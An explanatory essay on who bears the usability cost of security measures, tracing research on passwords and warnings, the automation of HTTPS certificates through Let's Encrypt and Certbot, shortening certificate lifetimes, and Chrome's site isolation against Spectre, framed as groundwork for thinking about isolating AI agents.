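# Security Measures That Stopped Costing Users Convenience, Measures That Did Not, and What This Says About Isolating AI Agents

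## What a security measure costs and who bears the cost

Computer security keeps people and programs from reading, changing or blocking information against the wishes of whoever controls it. Its measures range from passwords and software updates to encryption and the separation of one program from another. Nearly all of them also burden users, who may have to wait, make a choice they don't understand or give up a feature they relied on. Some of these burdens are now barely noticeable. Most web traffic, for example, is encrypted without any action by the person browsing. Other measures stayed so laborious that few people adopted them. Anyone designing a new measure has to ask whether its burden on users is inherent in the protection or whether somebody else can carry it. Designers face the same question with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, running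 code and acting on accounts or files, because the people who run them want to limit what an agent can reach without making it useless.

### Kinds of cost and the people who pay

The usability cost of a security measure is the burden it places on the people who use or run a system. The most visible burden is extra steps, as when a bank customer types a password and then a code from a phone. Some measures require decisions, such as whether to continue to a website after the browser warns of a problem that the reader cannot judge. Others take time, such as a three-minute scan of an office laptop every morning. Measures also cause errors, and someone who mistypes a new password three times may lock the account. Some measures remove functions. For example, a mail server that strips every attachment containing a program also strips the one a colleague needed.

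Security decisions deserve particular suspicion because they can take users' effort and give them nothing in return. Angela Sasse, a computer scientist who has studied security at work since the 1990s, cited an old interface design rule that pop-up boxes should never appear for common events. Security warnings break this rule. They are mostly false alarms and the consequences of ignoring them are invisible, so, as Sasse (2017) put it, users have formed a habit of swatting them away. Smith reports in *Experts Are Not Infallible* that, in a study of the encrypted web connections of more than 300,000 people, 1.54 percent of connections failed the browser's check for harmless reasons. If an attacker intercepted one connection in a million, a million connections would produce 15,401 warnings, of which 15,400 would be false.

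Four parties can bear a usability cost: the end user, the administrator who runs systems for other people, the programmer who writes applications, and the platform vendor, meaning the company or project behind the browser, phone or operating system on which those applications run. Smith's case was HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which depends on certificates, signed files that a web server uses to prove to a browser that it controls its domain name. Users see the warnings, administrators install the certificates, and programmers write apps that have to check them. Android's standard code checked certificates correctly, but a programmer who wanted anything unusual, such as a test server with a homemade certificate, had to write custom code. Among 13,500 popular free Android apps, about 17 percent of those that used HTTPS contained code that failed to check certificates properly,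 and 790 apps accepted any certificate. One developer explained that Android offered no easy warning message to show users, so accepting everything was much simpler. Users of such apps did no work and saw no warning, but they had lost the protection and had no way of knowing it.

Changing a security measure can remove work or move it to someone else. If an employer stops making staff change their passwords every ninety days, nobody has to do that work anymore. Automatic software updates, which *Security Design* (Schneier, 2016) counts among the field's real advances, move work from users to the vendor. Users no longer have to remember to update, because the vendor's engineers have built and now maintain a system that does it for them. Work can also move to users. *When User Needs Meet Power* (Parkin, 2025) gives the example of self-service password resets, which organizations present as giving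 staff control over their own accounts, but which also save the employer helpdesk wages.

The residual cost is the part of a usability cost that remains after the engineering is done. Parkin worries that users will bear it while the people who made the change consider the matter closed. When researchers recommended that organizations abolish password expiry, some organizations only lengthened the interval. Parkin suggests that regulation should ideally shift usability costs to the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For flaws in widely used software, that will often be the vendor.

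### Walls, doors and rules

Many of the security measures that have been hardest to make convenient are forms of isolation, which means keeping programs or data apart so that a fault or attack in one part cannot reach the others. The standard picture comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that set out much of the field's vocabulary. It describes an impenetrable wall around each thing that needs protection, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door.

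In the simplest example, hardware keeps each program within its own part of memory. The machine stores the lowest address the program may use and the number of locations it may use from there. Every time the program refers to memory, a circuit checks the address and blocks the access if it is out of range. Each program runs as though it had a slower computer to itself. The people using the machine make no decisions and take no extra steps.

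Such complete isolation is of limited use to people who work together. As Saltzer and Schroeder remarked, a user of such a system might as well have a private computer. Once anything is allowed to cross the boundary, somebody has to write a policy, which is the set of rules for what may cross. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights that agent is responsible for. A sandbox applies the same idea to software by providing a restricted environment in which a program can reach only what someone has given it.

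Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles govern how much access the policy should allow. The first is that the default should be no access, because a mistaken refusal soon draws a complaint, whereas a mistaken permission may go unnoticed for years. The second is least privilege, which gives every program and user only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Both are sound security advice, and both create work. Each mistaken refusal interrupts someone. Least privilege requires somebody to know what the job needs and to update the privileges as the job changes, and Saltzer and Schroeder called such changes a severe complication at every level of protection. The boundary around a program can be little trouble for users. Most of the inconvenience of isolation comes from controlling what may cross that boundary, and it falls on whoever has to write the policy or live with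 its mistakes.

### Whether security and usability must trade off

The last of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, psychological acceptability, concerns the people who use a security mechanism. The interface should be easy enough that "users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly." The mechanism should also match users' existing idea of what they want to protect, since people who must translate that idea into "a radically different specification language" will make errors. Users still have to apply the mechanism, but the work is easier. Saltzer and Schroeder did not promise that every mechanism could meet this standard. They offered all eight principles as warnings, and a design that violates one calls for careful review.

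The principle had little influence on how organizations treated their staff. By the 1990s many security departments regarded users as careless and unmotivated, a risk to be controlled. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse examined why people broke the rules. Their work grew out of the rising cost of password resets at the British telephone company BT. Sasse later recounted in *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that BT staff could not cope with the workload created by the password policies and found ways around them. Adams and Sasse concluded that insecure behavior often results from how a mechanism is implemented and from users' lack of knowledge. They wanted security departments to talk to users and design for their needs. The same year, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar reported that most participants in their study could not use the encryption program PGP successfully.

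Sasse later took a stronger position, that the tradeoff between security and usability is a myth. In 2016 she and Matthew Smith edited a magazine issue on the relationship between the two, which they introduced with *The security-usability tradeoff myth* (Sasse and Smith, 2016). The issue also included a roundtable on where the myth came from, *Debunking Security-Usability Tradeoff Myths* (Sasse, Smith and colleagues, 2016).

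"Myth" is a strong word for a conflict that employees say they run into at work. *Comply or die is dead* draws on interviews in which 126 employees explained why they did not comply with security policies, and one reason was a perceived conflict between security and productive work. Smith himself has since co-written guidance for software developers "who must weigh usability and security tradeoffs" (Gorski, Lo Iacono and Smith, 2023).

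Specifying whether the mechanism stays the same resolves much of the disagreement about whether security reduces convenience. With a fixed mechanism such as passwords, more protection usually does mean more effort, because users need longer passwords and a different one for every account. A different mechanism can add protection without adding effort. One of Schneier's examples is opening a Word file in Google Docs, which keeps any malicious code in the file away from the user's own computer and spares the user from having to judge whether the file is safe. This still has drawbacks, since the file may lose some of its formatting and Google now holds a copy. A designer may therefore learn little about a possible replacement from a trade-off in the current tool, even if that trade-off is real. Whether a better mechanism exists and whether anyone has a reason to build it have to be assessed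 separately for each measure.

### User effort as a budget

A measure can also fail even if it takes little effort, because other measures have already used up users' patience. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two companies. They found that people follow security rules up to a threshold, beyond which compliance declines, and proposed that organizations manage compliance like a financial budget. Seventeen interviews are too few to show where that threshold lies. But the idea explains why a security department that judges each new rule separately will demand too much of users, because each rule seems to require little effort while all of them use up the same patience.

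Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, put numbers on a similar thought. People who ignore security advice are usually behaving rationally, argued Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, because everyone pays for the advice every day and only the few who would otherwise have become victims gain from it. Write Δp for the amount by which the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H for the harm a victim suffers. The advice is worth following only if

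yearly cost of the effort < Δp × H.

Suppose a bank teaches a million customers to check web addresses for signs of phishing, the use of imitation websites to collect passwords, and the check takes each customer five seconds a day. That is about half an hour a year per customer, or 507,000 hours in total. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37 percent of users a year and assumed that each victim lost ten hours recovering. Among a million customers, that makes 3,700 victims and 37,000 lost hours. If the advice halves the number of victims, it saves 18,500 hours, so customers spend about 27 hours for every hour saved. Even if the advice stopped all phishing, it would save as much time as it took only if the check lasted about a third of a second a day. Herley's own example assumed a full minute a day, in which case the advice took 164 times as much of users' time as the phishing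 did.

The calculation uses a phishing rate from 2009 or earlier, and Herley stressed that for many attacks nobody knew the rate at all. The harm he counted was the individual user's, which was mostly lost time because American banks generally refunded stolen money. The result can reverse when one person's lapse exposes many others. A hospital clerk whose stolen password opens the patient records may lose ten hours, but the hospital and its patients lose far more. Herley concluded that the people giving security advice had assigned no value to users' time, but he did not conclude that the advice was worthless.

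His arithmetic also shows why moving work from users to a vendor can save so much time. If a browser vendor spent 100,000 hours of engineering on a filter that made those five seconds a day unnecessary, a million users would save that much time in about ten weeks, and they would go on saving it. But the saved time goes to the users, so the vendor needs its own reason to build the filter. Parkin observes that an improvement for users may take resources that a manager or company would rather use elsewhere. Competition is sometimes reason enough. Parkin cites work by Dinei Florêncio and Herley on commercial websites, whose owners kept their password rules simple so that their sites would not be more trouble to use than their rivals' sites.

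### A five-entry account

Theofanos noted in *Is Usable Security an Oxymoron?* (2020) that usable security has no formal definition. Measures as different as encrypted messaging and a phone's app sandbox can still be compared if each is described with the same five entries. Automatic software updates are the example here.

| Entry | What it records | Automatic software updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before | The kind and size of the usability cost at the start | Remembering to look for updates, then fetching and installing them |
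| Bearer before | Who paid it | End users |
| What changed | The engineering, or the decision to drop a requirement | The vendor's software fetches and installs updates by itself |
| Residual cost and its bearer | What remains, and who pays it now | Restarts and the occasional faulty update, for users; testing and distribution, for the vendor |
| Security actually gained | The attacks that fail now and would have succeeded before | Attackers have less time to exploit a flaw that the vendor has already fixed |

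The fourth entry often needs more than one name, because a cost removed from the user may shift partly to an administrator and partly to a programmer who never agreed to it. The fifth needs separate evidence, because the effort a measure requires doesn't show how much protection it gives. Herley's example was a strong password, which does nothing to protect someone whose computer already has a keylogger, a program that records every key pressed, however hard the password is to remember.

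## Automating the server operator's work with free HTTPS certificates

HTTPS takes almost no effort from the person browsing. For most of the web's history, the work fell on the server operator, who runs the machine behind the website. Operators had to get each certificate from a certificate authority (CA), an organization that browsers trust to check who controls a domain name and sign a certificate for it. In 2015 the five largest commercial CAs charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues in *Let's Encrypt*. Installing it often took more than an hour, and operators failed to renew about 20 percent of certificates on time. That year, 55 to 70 percent of page loads were still unencrypted.

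### Getting a certificate by hand

In 2015, an operator first chose a CA. GoDaddy charged $69 and Symantec $399 for certificates that browsers treated identically. The operator then generated a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one that stayed on the server and a public one for the certificate. Next came a certificate signing request, a block of text containing the public key and the domain name. The CA took payment and required proof that the operator controlled the domain, such as a particular file placed on the website. The certificate could take days to arrive. The operator then copied it to the server along with the intermediate certificates that link it to the CA, edited the server's configuration files and restarted the server. The operator had to repeat the whole procedure about a year later.

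In *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing* (2017), Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues watched 28 students attempt most of this. All had taken security courses and scored well on a qualifying quiz, and 17 had experience as system administrators. Each had two hours to secure an Apache web server for an imaginary company facing a security audit, while thinking aloud. The researchers built a mock CA with a very simple web page, so participants didn't have to shop or pay for a certificate. Even so, four participants never reached a valid configuration, and only four earned an A on the scale of a widely used test of HTTPS servers. Nineteen had to redo the signing request, most often because they had filled in the domain name incorrectly. Participants visited an average of 60 websites looking for instructions, and most were annoyed that the instructions conflicted.

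Such mistakes also affect visitors, because a certificate that has expired or has the wrong name triggers one of the false warnings that users learned to ignore.

### The same steps as a protocol

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 as a CA that charges nothing and issues certificates without human involvement. A nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), runs it. Its founders designed a protocol called ACME, short for Automatic Certificate Management Environment, through which a program on the server deals with the CA. The best-known of these programs is Certbot, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The exchange goes as follows:

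1. Certbot generates the keys and requests a certificate for a domain, such as example.com.
2. The CA answers with a challenge that only someone in control of the domain can meet. Certbot may have to place a file containing a given token on the website, or add a given entry to the domain's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names.
3. Certbot puts the file or the entry in place, and the CA looks for it from several points on the internet, so that an attacker who diverts traffic near one data center cannot fool every check. Let's Encrypt planned to go from five such checks to seven in November 2026, as Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) reported.
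4. The CA signs the certificate and sends it back. Certbot installs it and changes the server's configuration.
5. Before the certificate expires, Certbot goes through the exchange again.

The founders could automate all this because they limited the certificates to confirming that the requester controls the domain, which a machine can check. Other CAs also sold certificates for which their staff examined business registration documents. Let's Encrypt doesn't offer these because people have to read the documents, and research had found that visitors did not notice or understand the difference between the types of certificate anyway.

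HTTPS provides correspondingly narrow protection. It stops someone on the network between browser and server from reading or altering pages, but it does not show that the website is honest. A phisher who registers a domain can get a certificate for it as easily as a bank can.

### Laboratory tests of Certbot

Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues (2019) compared the automated and manual procedures in *A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot*. Thirty-one computer science students each set up HTTPS on an Apache server twice, once with Certbot and once by hand, and the researchers alternated which method came first. Students had up to two hours with Certbot and three by hand.

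Of the 31 students, 28 (90 percent) succeeded with Certbot and 16 (52 percent) succeeded by hand. All 16 who succeeded by hand also succeeded with Certbot. Those 16 took a median of 18 minutes with Certbot and 65 minutes without it.

Less experienced students gained the most from Certbot. Of the seven students who had previously configured six or more web servers, six managed both methods. Of the 18 who had configured between one and five, nine managed both and eight managed only Certbot. The cryptography caused little trouble, since every student who reached the signing request created one. Students failed at serving the file that proved control of the domain, at file permissions and at Apache's configuration files. Certbot automated seven steps and added two, installing it and running it.

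Certbot also caused an error of its own, because its instructions did not mention that a certificate for example.com does not cover www.example.com. Three of the 16 students who finished both tasks ended up with a mismatched name on their Certbot server, which would have set off browser warnings. Some students also disliked not knowing what the program had done to their server, and one compared it to a black box. Tiefenau and colleagues caution against applying their percentages to working administrators, who are unlikely to struggle with file permissions.

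Two smaller experiments by Bernhard and colleagues, which Tiefenau and colleagues summarize, were inconclusive. In one, nine people tried both methods. Four completed the task with Let's Encrypt and none completed it manually. For the other, Bernhard and colleagues sought more skilled participants and assigned five to each method, and three in each group succeeded. These results are consistent with a benefit that shrinks as skill grows, but groups of five are too small to establish this. Most of the evidence here comes from the larger study, which measured only the first installation and did not follow anyone through months of renewals.

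A certificate does not guarantee a working website either. Tiefenau and colleagues cite a measurement by Manousis and colleagues in which only half of the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate presented a valid one on the standard HTTPS port. Tiefenau and colleagues also doubt that Certbot's approach would carry over easily to tasks such as configuring a company firewall. Experts agree on safe settings for HTTPS, and one set of defaults suits nearly every website. But the right firewall rules depend on the company, so someone there still has to choose them.

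### Pressure from browsers

Free certificates made HTTPS cheap, but operators whose websites worked well enough over unencrypted HTTP still had little reason to switch. Browser vendors gradually gave them reasons. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people against typing passwords and card numbers into HTTP pages (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*). Google's search engine was already ranking HTTPS pages slightly higher. Chrome later labeled HTTP pages in general "Not secure" in the address bar.

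The next stage was to upgrade connections automatically. In 2022 Chrome gained an optional setting called "Always Use Secure Connections". With it on, the browser tries HTTPS first, even when a link specifies HTTP, and shows a warning if the website has no HTTPS version. The user can click past the warning. Chrome turned on a version of this setting for more than a billion users of its enhanced protection mode earlier in 2026, and for everyone in October. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), who announced the change in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, considered the label inadequate because people overlook it and because it appears only after the data has traveled unprotected. The label never appears when an HTTP address immediately redirects the browser to an HTTPS one, although an attacker can hijack that brief connection.

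In 2015 a warning before every HTTP page would have interrupted more than half of all page loads. By 2025 HTTP pages were rare enough for Google to try the warnings on a small percentage of Chrome users. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Chrome limited the warnings by not repeating them for HTTP websites that a user visits regularly, and by exempting private addresses such as those of home routers.

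These counts of interruptions are good evidence that the warning causes users little inconvenience, but they don't measure how many people clicked through or how many attacks the warning stopped. In the trial, Google could warn users without interrupting them often because operators had already moved nearly all public websites to HTTPS, and most operators were likely to do that only once certificates were free and easy to install.

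### How far encryption spread

HTTPS accounted for roughly 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent around 2020, depending on the operating system. Thompson and colleagues report that progress has largely stopped since then. Let's Encrypt grew between 2015 and 2020, but so did pressure from browsers and search rankings to adopt HTTPS, and the US government required it on federal websites. It is impossible to tell from the adoption figures alone how much each of these contributed. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) claims a leading role for Let's Encrypt but not all the credit.

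Figures from Firefox are lower. According to ISRG (2025), HTTPS rose from below 30 percent of Firefox page loads worldwide to about 80 percent in roughly five years and has stayed there, while the figure for the United States is close to 95 percent. ISRG suspects that much of the remainder comes from organizations' internal websites but says it knows little else about it. Chrome's data partly support this. Excluding private addresses raises the HTTPS share from 84 percent to nearly 97 percent on Linux, and from 95 to 98 percent on Windows.

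But American companies also have internal websites, so those sites cannot easily explain why the world lags the United States by 15 points. Some of the gap is probably regional. In 2017 Felt and colleagues found markedly less HTTPS in East Asia than elsewhere.

The two browsers also differed in whose data they collected and which pages they counted. At the time of that study, Firefox collected data only from the 0.7 percent of users who had volunteered, while Chrome collected it from everyone who had not declined. Firefox mostly ignored pages reloaded from its cache, and Chrome left out PDF files. Browsing habits affect the result too. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who read the same nine HTTP pages from a Google search. If one opens each page in a new tab and the other returns to Google after each page, HTTPS accounts for 10 percent of the first person's page loads and 50 percent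 of the second's. A 15-point difference between browsers is therefore weak evidence of how well either one protects its users.

### What shorter certificate lifetimes would cost by hand

Let's Encrypt has always limited its certificates to 90 days, while other CAs offered a year or more. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen private key, which matters because some browsers and other programs never check whether a CA has revoked a certificate. The founders also hoped the limit would lead operators to automate renewal, because they expected few people to put up with doing it manually every quarter.

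Let's Encrypt plans to shorten its default certificate lifetime to 64 days on February 10, 2027, and to 45 days on February 16, 2028, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025). Arghire (2026) reported in *Let's Encrypt Cuts Default Certificate Validity to 64 Days* that the plan still stood in October 2026. Other CAs must make similar cuts because the CA/Browser Forum, a consortium of CAs and browser vendors, has set a maximum lifetime of 47 days from March 2029.

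Suppose each manual renewal takes one hour. An operator who always renews on the last day spends one hour a year on a one-year certificate, about four hours on 90-day certificates and nearly eight on 47-day certificates. Renewing that late is reckless, and Let's Encrypt suggests renewing about two thirds of the way through the lifetime, which raises each total by half.

| Lifetime | Renewals a year, on the last day | Renewals a year, at two thirds | Hours a year for 100 certificates, at two thirds |
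|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.0 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 6.1 | 608 |
| 47 days | 7.8 | 11.6 | 1,165 |

If certificates lasted 47 days, an organization with 100 of them would need more than half of one employee's working year to renew them by hand. It would also have more chances to miss a renewal. If operators missed one in five, as they did before Let's Encrypt, the chance of getting through a year without a lapse would be 80 percent with one renewal, 41 percent with four and 17 percent with eight. With frequent practice, operators would probably miss fewer renewals, so the last two figures are pessimistic.

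The industry can shorten certificate lifetimes only because renewal can be automated. When a program does the renewing, CAs can require it eight times a year without creating extra work for most operators. Shorter lifetimes do create more work for anyone who still renews by hand, and they will break some careless automation as well. A script that renews every 60 days works with 90-day certificates but fails with 45-day ones. To prevent such failures, Let's Encrypt offers ACME Renewal Information, a signal that indicates when the program on the server should renew.

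### Costs that automation left behind

Private network addresses remain the largest gap. Many home routers share the address 192.168.0.1. Because nobody owns that address, no CA can verify who controls it, so the owner of a router, printer or internal company server has no simple way to get a certificate that browsers trust. Chrome's exemption spares users the warnings but leaves these connections unencrypted. The risk is smaller than on the public web because an attacker has to be on the same local network.

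Operators whose servers do have public names still have to prove that they control those names, which Let's Encrypt calls the hardest part of automation for many of its users. The existing challenges require giving the ACME program live access to the web server or to the domain's DNS records, which some organizations are reluctant to do. Operators will also have to prove control more often, because Let's Encrypt plans to cut the time it accepts a proof from 30 days to seven hours by 2028. Its solution is a new type of challenge, developed with industry partners, that requires the operator to add a single DNS entry, which can then stay unchanged.

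Certificates also still expire when automation breaks. If a renewal program stops working after a server upgrade, an operator who no longer thinks about renewal may learn of it from visitors who cannot get past a browser warning. Let's Encrypt used to email reminders, but ended them in 2025 because it no longer wanted to store millions of subscribers' addresses. This improved subscribers' privacy but left them with the small task of setting up their own monitoring, which Let's Encrypt now advises.

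The risk of relying on a single large issuer is harder to measure. Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites by the end of 2025, up from 492 million a year earlier. ISRG ran it on about $3 million in 2018, plus in-kind support from outside, and had 13 full-time staff in 2019. Sponsors and donors fund it, and ISRG worries that people won't think to contribute if they never have to think about certificates.

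A long outage would be serious, and shorter certificate lifetimes leave less time to repair one. An operator who renews two thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime has 30 days left with a 90-day certificate, 15 days with a 45-day one and two days with the six-day certificates that Let's Encrypt also offers. Because ACME is an open standard, operators can switch to another CA that supports it. Other CAs have never had to take on hundreds of millions of websites within two weeks, so it is unclear whether they could.

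### Replacing a quarter of the web's certificates

A CA signs certificates with its own private key, and anyone who obtained that key could impersonate any website. In early December 2026, US government agencies announced, without naming an algorithm, that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting cryptography in use. On December 3, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave CAs and operators about fifteen weeks to stop relying on P-256 CA keys, a common type named after the 256-bit elliptic curve it uses. Google plans for Chrome to show a full-page warning, starting March 15, 2027, on any website whose certificate depends on such a key.

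Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, put the share of unexpired certificates that depend on such keys at 23 percent and found that nearly all of them will expire before the deadline anyway. A 90-day certificate issued on the day of the announcement expires on March 3. If the CA has switched to a different key by then, the website gets an acceptable replacement at its next renewal and its operator need not notice. Under the one-year lifetimes common in 2015, a certificate issued the same day would have had more than eight months left at the deadline, and somebody would have had to replace it early. As Pogorelec (2026) explained in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, an operator who installs certificates by hand still has to check the CA keys in the chain and obtain a replacement in time.

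The work falls mainly on three CAs, which account for nearly all the affected certificates. Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, accounts for about two thirds. Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, says it chose P-256 because the signatures are smaller and quicker to check, which made the web slightly faster. Its engineers now have to prepare new keys during weeks when many companies forbid changes to their systems. Let's Encrypt's elliptic-curve CA keys are already the larger 384-bit kind, according to its *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026), so Chrome's rule does not affect them.

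Chrome's rule also doesn't cover websites' own keys, many of which are P-256, though Google urges operators to replace those too. Certbot can make this change for most of its users. The EFF is preparing an update to the program, which serves nearly 50 million domains (Portnoy and Warren, 2026, *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites*). The update changes the default key type, and most websites will get the new type at their next renewal (Faisal, 2026, *Certbot Is Dropping P-256 for P-384 Across Nearly 50 Million Domains*). Operators who chose a key type by hand will keep that type until they remove the setting.

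The deadline is still ahead, and some websites will surely miss it, but few other systems could attempt such a change in fifteen weeks. American telephone carriers, for example, sign caller ID information to show that a number is genuine. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) found that 16 of the 19 root keys behind those signatures are P-256. The carriers have a governing authority and a list of trusted CAs, much as the web does, but new certificates will not help them until every carrier's equipment can handle a second type of signature.

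## Absorbing the cost of browser site isolation in engineering

HTTPS protects a web page on its way to the browser. Once there, the page shares the browser with the user's other open pages, any of which may be hostile. Site isolation keeps them apart by giving each website its own process, a running program whose memory the operating system prevents other programs from accessing. Google turned it on for everyone using Chrome on a desktop or laptop in mid-2018. Users didn't have to install or decide anything. Chrome used more memory and had small delays, and Google spent five years on the engineering that kept both low.

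### Several websites in one process

Chrome has a single browser process, which can reach the user's files, the network and saved passwords, and several renderer processes. A renderer process reads a page's code, runs its JavaScript (the programming language of web pages) and works out what to draw on the screen. It runs in a sandbox and can reach anything outside it only through the browser process, so an attacker who takes over a renderer through a bug doesn't control the computer.

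The major browsers moved to this kind of design around 2009. It protected the computer from websites but did much less to protect websites from each other, because one renderer process often held pages from several of them. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, gives several reasons for this sharing. Many pages embed other pages in iframes, such as ads or payment forms, and Chrome usually ran an iframe in the same process as the page around it. When a user clicked a link, Chrome also tended to keep the new page in the old process, because other windows there might need to exchange messages with it. When too many processes were running, Chrome reused existing ones to save memory.

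Sites that shared a process depended on the same-origin policy, which lets a page's scripts read only content from the page's own origin (the same scheme, host name and port). The renderer that ran the pages also enforced this policy, so a hostile page could open a bank's page in an iframe or a pop-up, exploit a bug in the renderer and read the bank's page from their shared memory. Google's engineers started work on site isolation to stop such attacks, which became more common as easier targets such as Java applets disappeared from the web.

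### How Spectre reads another page's memory

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that needs no bug in the browser. It exploits speculative execution, which modern processors use to save time. When a program reaches a condition that depends on data still on its way from memory, the processor predicts the outcome from earlier runs and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data that is much faster than main memory.

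Suppose a script reads item number *i* of a list, but only if the list has that many items. An attack then goes roughly as follows:

1. The hostile page runs this code thousands of times with valid values of *i*, until the processor expects the condition to hold.
2. The page then supplies a value of *i* far beyond the end of the list, which points to one character of a password that another page holds in the same process.
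3. The processor reads the character before it has checked the condition. The script uses the character to pick one of 256 places in its own memory and load it.
4. The processor discovers the mistake and discards the result, but the chosen place remains in the cache.
5. The script times a read from each of the 256 places. The one fast read reveals the character.

Browser vendors could not fix this weakness the way they fix a programming error, because it is in the hardware. Chip makers are unlikely to give up speculative execution because it makes processors much faster.

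### Three responses to the attack

Most vendors began by making the browser's clocks less exact, so that scripts could not tell a fast read from a slow one. They rounded times to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond and added random jitter. They also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, a feature that lets parts of a web program share memory, because a counter running in shared memory can serve as a very precise clock. These changes disrupted the work of web programmers who had legitimate uses for these features, including those behind the web version of the design program AutoCAD.

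Coarse clocks turned out to be weak protection. Attackers can build their own clocks in many ways, or repeat and amplify the difference between a fast and a slow read until a coarse clock detects it. In *iLeakage*, Kim, van Schaik and colleagues (2023) used no clock and instead raced two operations to see which finished first. Their test program read memory in Safari, Firefox and the privacy browser Tor with 96 to 99 percent accuracy, at about 8 to 11 bits a second. Reading an eight-character password at that rate takes six to eight seconds, once the attacker knows where it is.

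Vendors also changed their JavaScript compilers, which translate a page's code into processor instructions. A compiler can add instructions that halt speculation at dangerous points or force an out-of-range index back into range. Some of these changes slowed certain workloads by up to 15 percent, which would mean slower pages for users. The protection was also incomplete, because researchers kept finding new variants of the attack, and Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that blocking all of them in the compiler was impractical.

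Site isolation assumes that a hostile page can read everything in its own process, so it keeps other sites' data out of that process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019), the Google engineers' account of the project, explains that this works without making clocks less precise and also covers variants that compilers handle badly. It also stops older attacks that exploit renderer bugs. Another advantage for Google was that the work was already years along when Spectre became public. Mozilla later came to the same view for Firefox. The Hacker News (2021) quoted Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze as saying that only the operating system's separation of processes could protect memory against such attacks.

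### Splitting one page across processes

Putting separate tabs in separate processes was fairly easy, but doing the same for iframes was hard because browser engines were built when one process held the whole page and any part of the program could traverse all its frames.

When a page from a.com contains a frame from b.com, Chrome now runs two renderers. The a.com renderer holds the a.com page, with a proxy in place of the frame. The proxy contains none of the frame's content and supports only the few actions that the web already allowed between sites, such as sending a message or closing a window. If the a.com page sends the frame a message, the proxy passes it to the browser process, which delivers it to the real frame in the b.com renderer. Web programmers rarely have to know about this, because code that sent such a message never relied on an immediate answer.

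Site isolation also required changes to the browser's own features, including printing, screen readers, spellchecking, zoom, drag and drop, form filling and searching for a word on a page. Word search used to run in a single process that held every frame. Now the browser process has to collect results from several renderers without revealing to one site whether the word occurs in another site's frame. Each renderer draws only its own frames, and a separate process assembles the picture, because a hostile page could otherwise copy what another site's frame displays.

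The engineers also had to stop pages from fetching other sites' data into their own process. Web pages can load images, scripts and style sheets from other sites, so a hostile page could request a bank's account data as if it were an image. No image would appear, but the data would already be in the renderer's memory, where a Spectre attack could read it. The engineers therefore added a filter to Chrome, Cross-Origin Read Blocking, which withholds other sites' HTML, JSON and XML files, the formats most likely to carry private data.

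This filter could have broken a large part of the web, because many servers label JavaScript files as HTML. Blocking by label alone would have stopped 20 percent of responses. Chrome instead checks the beginning of the file and blocks it only if the content matches the label or the server has sent a header that makes the label binding. This reduced the blocked share to less than 1 percent, and most of those cases had no visible effect. When the check is inconclusive, Chrome lets the file through, because the engineers accepted weaker protection for some files to avoid breaking websites. Allowing files by default is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access by default.

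Finally, the browser process records which site each renderer belongs to. If the renderer for a.com requests b.com's cookies or passwords, the browser process can refuse and shut down the renderer, because an uncompromised renderer would never make that request.

All this took about 4,000 sets of changes by around 350 people, although 20 people made 72 percent of the changes. The changes added or altered almost 450,000 lines of code in 9,000 files.

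### Saving memory and time

A page with four iframes, each from a different site, now needs five renderers instead of one. Without further work, the extra renderers would have used a good deal of memory and made users wait while new processes started.

Chrome saves memory by letting pages share a process if they belong to the same site. An iframe from example.com joins any existing example.com process, even one that serves another tab. Full pages in separate tabs get their own processes until the number of processes passes a limit that depends on the machine, and then they share too. But a slow or crashing frame can affect others from the same site.

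Chrome starts a new process while the request for the page is still traveling over the network, so the two waits overlap. It also lets the old page finish its closing tasks in the background. Neither helps much when the user presses the back button and the page is already stored on the computer. For such cases, Chrome keeps a spare renderer running that isn't yet assigned to a site. Chrome uses the spare for the next page that needs a process, then prepares another. It doesn't keep a spare on machines that are short of memory.

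### Borrowing a boundary that already existed

Chrome's engineers also had to decide how much of the web belongs in one process. Earlier research browsers, including Gazelle and IBOS, separated every origin, which matches the same-origin policy exactly. But pages can loosen that policy with an old feature called document.domain. For example, pages at mail.example.com and calendar.example.com can both declare themselves part of example.com and then read each other's content directly, but only if they share a process. Up to 13.4 percent of page loads used this feature, and isolating every origin would have risked breaking them.

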